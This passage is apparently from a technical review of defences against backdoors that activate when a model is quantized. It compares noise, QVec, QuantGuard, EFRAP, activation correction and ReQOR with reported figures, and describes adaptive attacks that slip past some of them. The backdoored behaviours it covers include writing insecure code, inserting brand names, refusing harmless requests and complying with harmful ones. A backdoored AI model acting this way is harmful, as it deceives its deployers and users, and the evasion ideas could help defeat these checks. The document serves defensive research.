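A deployer who doesn't have the trigger has to choose σ by its effect on clean accuracy. In every column of this table, using the most noise that lowers clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point gives the lowest attack success rate. But in three of the four columns, the trigger still works on at least a quarter of the images.

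**Task arithmetic** replaces the random push with a chosen one. In Yang and colleagues' method, QVec, the deployer quantizes the model once to see which way each weight moves. The deployer then pushes the original weights the opposite way and quantizes again:

δ = Q(W) − W

W′ = W − α · δ

Here W is the original weights, Q is quantization, and α is the strength of the push. The deployed model is Q(W′). The name comes from research in which subtracting one model's weights from another's gives a direction representing a task. Yang and colleagues treat δ as the direction of a malicious task.

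A trigger weight of 0.26 rounds to 0.3, so δ is 0.04. With α = 0.3, the new weight is 0.26 − 0.012 = 0.248, which rounds to 0.2. All four weights change in the same way, so the sum falls to 0.8 and the trigger fails. With α = 0.2, the new weight would be 0.252, which still rounds to 0.3, so the backdoor would survive.

The push makes each weight's rounding error 1 + α times as large. If the scale stays the same, a weight's stored value changes only when the enlarged error exceeds half a step. With α = 0.3, the original error must have been more than 0.385 of a step, which is true of about 23% of weights if the errors are evenly spread. QVec therefore reverses the rounding of only the weights with the largest errors.

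The direction of δ matters as well as its size. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the values of δ within each layer of a language model, suppression of the backdoor peaked at an α of about 0.8, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the unshuffled δ.

To choose α, the deployer tries several values on a small validation set and keeps those that preserve a set share of clean accuracy, such as 95%. If attack samples are available, the published procedure then picks the value with the lowest attack success rate, but deployers usually won't have such samples. If no value preserves enough accuracy, the procedure sets α to zero and returns the undefended model. This happened with a 4-bit ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet when Yang and colleagues required it to keep 98% of its clean accuracy, and the backdoor still worked on 96.6% of triggered images. A deployer should check that α is above zero before treating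 the model as defended.

QVec also works on language models. In the code-writing model StarCoder-1B, NF4 quantization activated an attack that left only 4.7% of the code secure. Adding noise raised this to 63.9% and QVec raised it to 88.8%, compared with 79.7% for the same model at full precision. In Gemma-2B, an attacked NF4 model inserted a brand name 89.3% of the time, and QVec cut this to 0.07%. But the model's MMLU score fell from 38.9 to 31.9, a large drop on a test where guessing scores 25.

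*Breaking the Rounding Trap* presents **QuantGuard**, which also protects language models before quantization. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) reports that QuantGuard uses gradient-based optimization to search for better rounding decisions, and that the standard version uses 1,000 harmless samples. Seo, Park and Park tested it on 36 combinations of model, attack and malicious behaviour. In 35 of them, at most 3.78% of attacks still succeeded. In the other, an attack on Gemma-2-2B's safety training, the model still complied with 63% of harmful requests.

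### During quantization

Li and colleagues' method, EFRAP, doesn't always round to the nearest stored value. It decides for each weight whether to round up or down:

stored integer = ⌊w / s⌋ + r, where r is 0 or 1

The brackets mean rounding down, so r = 1 rounds the weight up. EFRAP chooses the values of r one layer at a time by minimising the sum of three terms.

1. **Flipping.** This term is small when a weight rounds the opposite way from usual. It counts more for weights with large rounding errors.
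2. **Activation preservation.** This is the squared difference between the layer's outputs with the original weights and with the rounded ones, measured on clean images.
3. **A penalty for indecision.** During the search, r can take values between 0 and 1, and this term pushes it to one end or the other.

In the toy neuron, the flipping term favours rounding all four weights down, for a sum of 0.8. When the trigger pixels are bright, the activation term favours rounding two up and two down, because the resulting sum of 1.0 is closest to the original 1.04. Either rounding stops the backdoor.

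Real networks need both terms. With the flipping term alone, the two-step backdoor in a 4-bit ResNet-18 had a success rate of 5.73%, but the network's clean accuracy fell from 81.31% to 51.47%. Adding the activation term lowered the success rate to 1.68% and raised clean accuracy to 84.36%.

Li and colleagues gave EFRAP 1% of the training images (500 for CIFAR-10), without labels. Quantizing a ResNet-18 took about seven minutes on one graphics card. They tested three attacks on two datasets at 4 and 8 bits. EFRAP reduced the attack success rate from 96.37–100% without a defence to 0.50–4.25%, and clean accuracy rose in all twelve cases, by 0.6 to 10.7 percentage points. They suggest that accuracy rose because the backdoor had been taking up some of the compressed model's limited capacity.

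These results are a little less impressive because the original model in the initial CIFAR-10 reproduction of the two-step attack was only 86.43% accurate, well below what Ma and colleagues had reported. Another model, trained for longer, reached 93.02%. On the 8-bit version of that model, EFRAP left an attack success rate of 7.28% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.49% to 90.49%. On the 4-bit version, it cut the success rate to 0.64% without lowering accuracy.

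EFRAP replaces the normal quantizer, so a deployer can't combine it with another advanced quantizer. This is a bigger problem at low bit widths and for large models, where plain rounding loses the most accuracy.

### After quantization

Many of the same researchers developed a second defence, which repairs a model after any quantizer has compressed it. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) based it on an observation they call activation drift, described in *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*.

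Researchers took a ResNet-18 with a two-step backdoor, deleted neurons one at a time and measured how much each deletion weakened the backdoor. They then compared how quantization affected the neuron that mattered most and the one that mattered least. It clearly shifted the activations of the most important neuron, more on triggered images than on clean ones, and barely changed those of the least important.

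The shift on clean images makes a defence possible without the trigger. If a clean photograph has a value of 0.5 at each of the toy neuron's four trigger pixels, the original neuron's sum is 0.52 and the compressed neuron's is 0.60. A defender can see that difference and reduce it by lowering two of the compressed neuron's weights from 0.3 to 0.2, which brings the sum to 0.50. When the trigger later sets all four pixels to 1, the sum is 1.0 and the neuron does not fire.

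Drift doesn't reliably identify backdoor neurons, though, because some harmless neurons drift too, and the amount of drift doesn't closely follow a neuron's importance to the backdoor.

The repair, **layer-wise activation correction**, adjusts the weights of each layer in turn to make this distance small:

distance( W · x , Q(W′) · x )

W stands for the layer's original weights, W′ for the adjusted ones, and x for the inputs to the layer. The method needs no labels. Triggered images among the inputs even help, because the original model responds to them normally and the compressed model does not.

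A deployer rarely has triggered images, so the researchers added a step that imitates them. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which record the average and spread of the activations during training. Because the attacker trained the model on triggered images, these statistics partly reflect those images. The added step shifts the clean inputs very slightly so that their activations match the recorded statistics. Across repeated runs on one two-step backdoor, this reduced the standard deviation of the attack success rate from 1.77 to 0.22 percentage points.

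The tests used the same attacks and attacked models as the main EFRAP tests, but 5% of the training data instead of 1%. The attack success rate fell to between 0.39% and 2.08%, and clean accuracy rose in all twelve cases. On a vision transformer, the correction cut the attack success rate from 99.24% to 0.60%.

Li and colleagues also conclude that some advanced quantizers are probably immune to the existing attacks, because they already match layer outputs to preserve accuracy. Results for language models partly support this. Liu and Yan's agent backdoor failed under GPTQ, which corrects for rounding errors by matching layer outputs, but Egashira and colleagues' attack on code security worked once they had rebuilt it for GPTQ. Matching outputs seems to stop attacks designed for plain rounding, but an attack designed for a quantizer that matches outputs can still work.

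### ReQOR, a repair for language models

A language model writes one token at a time and feeds each back in, so small differences accumulate. Earlier layers also change an input before it reaches a late layer, so comparing the two models' activations at that layer would mix the layer's own rounding error with the differences that built up before it.

ReQOR separates the two by giving both versions of a layer the same input. It works as follows.

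1. Let the compressed model answer 50 harmless prompts, writing up to 16 tokens for each, and record the inputs to every layer.
2. Run each recorded input x through the original layer f and the compressed layer g, and save the difference f(x) − g(x).
3. Use singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, to find the directions in which these differences are largest.
4. Restore the original's output along those directions and leave the rest compressed:

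repaired(x) = g(x) + (f(x) − g(x)) · P

The matrix P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. The correction is a small adapter beside the compressed layer, so the deployer doesn't need to keep the original running.

Restoring 32 directions per layer raised the average size of the compressed models from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB. Restoring every direction found in the differences raised it to 4.90 GiB, about half the originals' 9.74 GiB. This increase follows from the formula, because if the directions covered a layer's whole output, P would change nothing and the repaired layer would be the original one.

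Which directions are restored matters more than how many. An attack made Qwen2.5-3B insert a brand name in 76.44% of its answers. Restoring the 32 largest directions cut this rate to zero, while restoring 32 random ones only reduced it to 64.31%.

Seo and colleagues point out that two existing tools for recovering lost accuracy, QERA-exact and EoRA, would give the same correction for layers without a bias term if they used the same calibration inputs. But when the correction restored a single direction, computing it from inputs recorded from the compressed model stopped every attack in nine tests, while using inputs recorded from the original model left up to 12.67% of attacks working.

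They compared ReQOR with earlier defences on four language models, using three attacks from the same family as Egashira and colleagues' and three behaviours: inserting a brand name, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. They also tried a fourth attack, which instead plants a few extremely large weights.

| Defence | Worst remaining success, first three attacks | Change in average MMLU score | Average success, large-weight attack |
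|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 68.17% |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 10.89% | −2.68 to +0.72 | 58.67% |
| QVec, α = 0.3 | 6.22% | −11.44 to −4.87 | 65.58% |
| QuantGuard | 63.00% (otherwise 3.78%) | −0.30 to +1.41 | 69.42% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 11.78% | +0.50 to +2.31 | 6.92% |
| ReQOR, all observed directions | 11.34% | +0.89 to +3.20 | 0.33% |

Plain noise did surprisingly well on the first three attacks, where ReQOR's main advantage was better MMLU scores. The methods differ much more clearly on the large-weight attack.

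The toy neuron from the pruning attack suggests why. It has four weights of 0.3 that respond to the trigger and four of −0.04 that mask them. Suppose the attacker puts a weight of 7 in the same group as the four masking weights. At 4 bits the step in that group becomes 1, so the masking weights round to 0 and no longer mask the backdoor. QVec with α = 0.3 moves them from −0.04 to −0.052, which still rounds to 0. Adding noise of 0.001 doesn't change the rounding either, and a method that only chooses between rounding up and down can only set them to 0 or −1. ReQOR can restore the small values because its adapter isn't limited to the grid of stored values.

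### How the image defences compare

Yang and colleagues tested most of the image defences against the same attacks. Their results for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet are below, with the attack success rate first and clean accuracy in brackets.

| Defence | Two-step, 8 bits | Joint, 8 bits | Two-step, 4 bits | Joint, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.99 (60.29) | 99.69 (60.26) | 96.60 (58.83) | 99.01 (58.35) |
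| Best noise level | 28.00 (61.91) | 4.86 (59.21) | 56.72 (56.92) | 99.21 (55.43) |
| QVec, keeping 95% of accuracy | 0.04 (58.95) | 1.48 (56.64) | 10.03 (56.95) | 1.30 (55.06) |
| EFRAP | 0.34 (58.42) | 6.81 (61.03) | 2.32 (56.85) | 2.85 (58.76) |
| Activation correction | 0.54 (59.64) | 7.25 (61.04) | 1.58 (57.58) | 0.32 (58.65) |

At 8 bits, QVec removed more of the backdoor than the other methods but lowered clean accuracy by between 1.3 and 3.6 percentage points. Activation correction gave the best balance between backdoor removal and clean accuracy at 4 bits. The comparison slightly favours noise and QVec, because the researchers could use the attack success rate when choosing σ and α.

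How well a defence works also depends on the network. In a 4-bit MobileNetV2 with the two-step backdoor, EFRAP and activation correction left attack success rates of 38.62% and 36.74%, and clean accuracy fell from 32.58% to about 20%. QVec cut the success rate to 1.69% and kept the accuracy. However, few people would deploy this model, because rounding had already damaged it badly. When their developers tested EFRAP and activation correction on a 4-bit MobileNetV2, both left success rates below 1.5%, but those tests used a joint attack and CIFAR-10. A good result with one attack and dataset may not carry over to another.

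### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who reads the same papers can design a backdoor to survive a particular defence.

Li and colleagues tried to defeat EFRAP by training a backdoor to work whether every weight is rounded the usual way or every weight is rounded the opposite way. At 8 bits, the backdoor succeeded on 100% of triggered images with the usual rounding and 98.57% with the opposite rounding, but on only 1.74% after EFRAP. It failed because EFRAP reverses the rounding of a different selection of weights in each layer, usually between 1% and 40% of them, and the backdoor wasn't trained for that change.

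A stronger attacker would run EFRAP at every step of training. The researchers estimated that this would take nearly 190 days on one graphics card for a single ResNet-18, so they ran a shortened EFRAP every 50 steps, and the attack failed. A well-funded attacker could afford the full version, but nobody knows yet whether that attack would work.

To counter activation correction, the researchers trained the model so that its original and compressed layers would give similar activations. The backdoor worked on 99.61% of triggered images without activation correction and on 1.65% with it.

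Yang and colleagues tried to defeat their own defence, QVec, with unusually large weights and activations. In an 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, QVec still cut the attack's success rate from 91.87% to 7.96%, and the attack itself had harmed the model, lowering clean accuracy from 90.23% to 61.23%. At 4 bits, QVec left a success rate of 20.30%. The researchers concluded that this attack was not an effective way around QVec. But the large-weight attack in Seo and colleagues' tests, which uses a similar idea, made QVec almost useless, and the released models still behaved normally at full precision. Researchers' failure to break their own defence is therefore weak evidence that others will fail too.

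Seo and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about ReQOR, but they name the most obvious approach, making the two models differ very little on ordinary inputs. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues tested a language model backdoor that also needs a trigger phrase, such as Liu and Yan's. Backdoors of this kind are the most likely to produce only a small difference on ordinary prompts.

The toy neuron suggests that activation correction would have nothing to correct if the trigger pixels are 0 in every calibration image, because the rounding errors in their weights would never affect the output on those images. ReQOR might still work. Suppose the same neuron has a fifth, ordinary input whose weight rounds from 0.53 to 0.50. That error shows up on clean images, and if ReQOR then restores this neuron's output, it restores the contribution of every weight, including the four on the trigger.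 To prevent this, an attacker would have to remove the fifth error as well.

| Method | Data needed | Against an attacker who knew it | Language models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | None | – | Mixed results | – |
| QVec | Small validation set | 5.48% to 20.30% left in image models, 0.33% in Gemma-2B | Works on some attacks, lowers MMLU scores | – |
| QuantGuard | 1,000 samples | – | Works on most attacks | – |
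| EFRAP | 1% of training data, no labels | 1.12% to 1.74% left | Designed for images | – |
| Activation correction | 5% of training data, no labels | 1.65% left | Designed for images | Accuracy changed by −0.01 to +1.94 points |
| ReQOR | 50 prompts | Not tested | Works on all four attacks, with up to about 12% left | No loss of performance |

A dash means that the answer can't be determined from these results. The last column matters because most models that a deployer treats will be clean. Noise and QVec reduce accuracy in several of the attacked models, and there is no obvious reason why they wouldn't do the same in clean ones.

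### When the original already contains the backdoor

None of these six methods is designed for an ordinary backdoor. EFRAP, activation correction and ReQOR all try to keep the compressed model close to the original, which helps only if the original behaves well. If the trigger already works in the original model, these methods preserve the backdoor. They might even strengthen a backdoor that rounding had weakened, such as the one in Hong and colleagues' ResNet18.

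The deployer can try to remove the backdoor from the original model before compressing it. One retraining method, FT-SAM, looks for weights that still perform well when their values change slightly. Li and colleagues tested it on seven ordinary backdoors, using 5% of the clean training data with labels. Attack success rates fell from 93.79–99.72% to 0.72–14.08%. The highest remaining rate was for a trigger pattern blended into the picture, and adding the step that imitates triggered images lowered it to 8.13%.

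FT-SAM cannot replace the other defences, because it left a two-step backdoor working on 96.80% of triggered images in an 8-bit Tiny ImageNet model. A deployer worried about both kinds of backdoor could retrain the original model with FT-SAM, then either compress it with EFRAP or repair it with activation correction after compression. The papers test these treatments separately, so the deployer would need to test the combination. Retraining also moves weights into new rounding intervals, so the deployer has to repeat any scans of the earlier compressed model on the final one.
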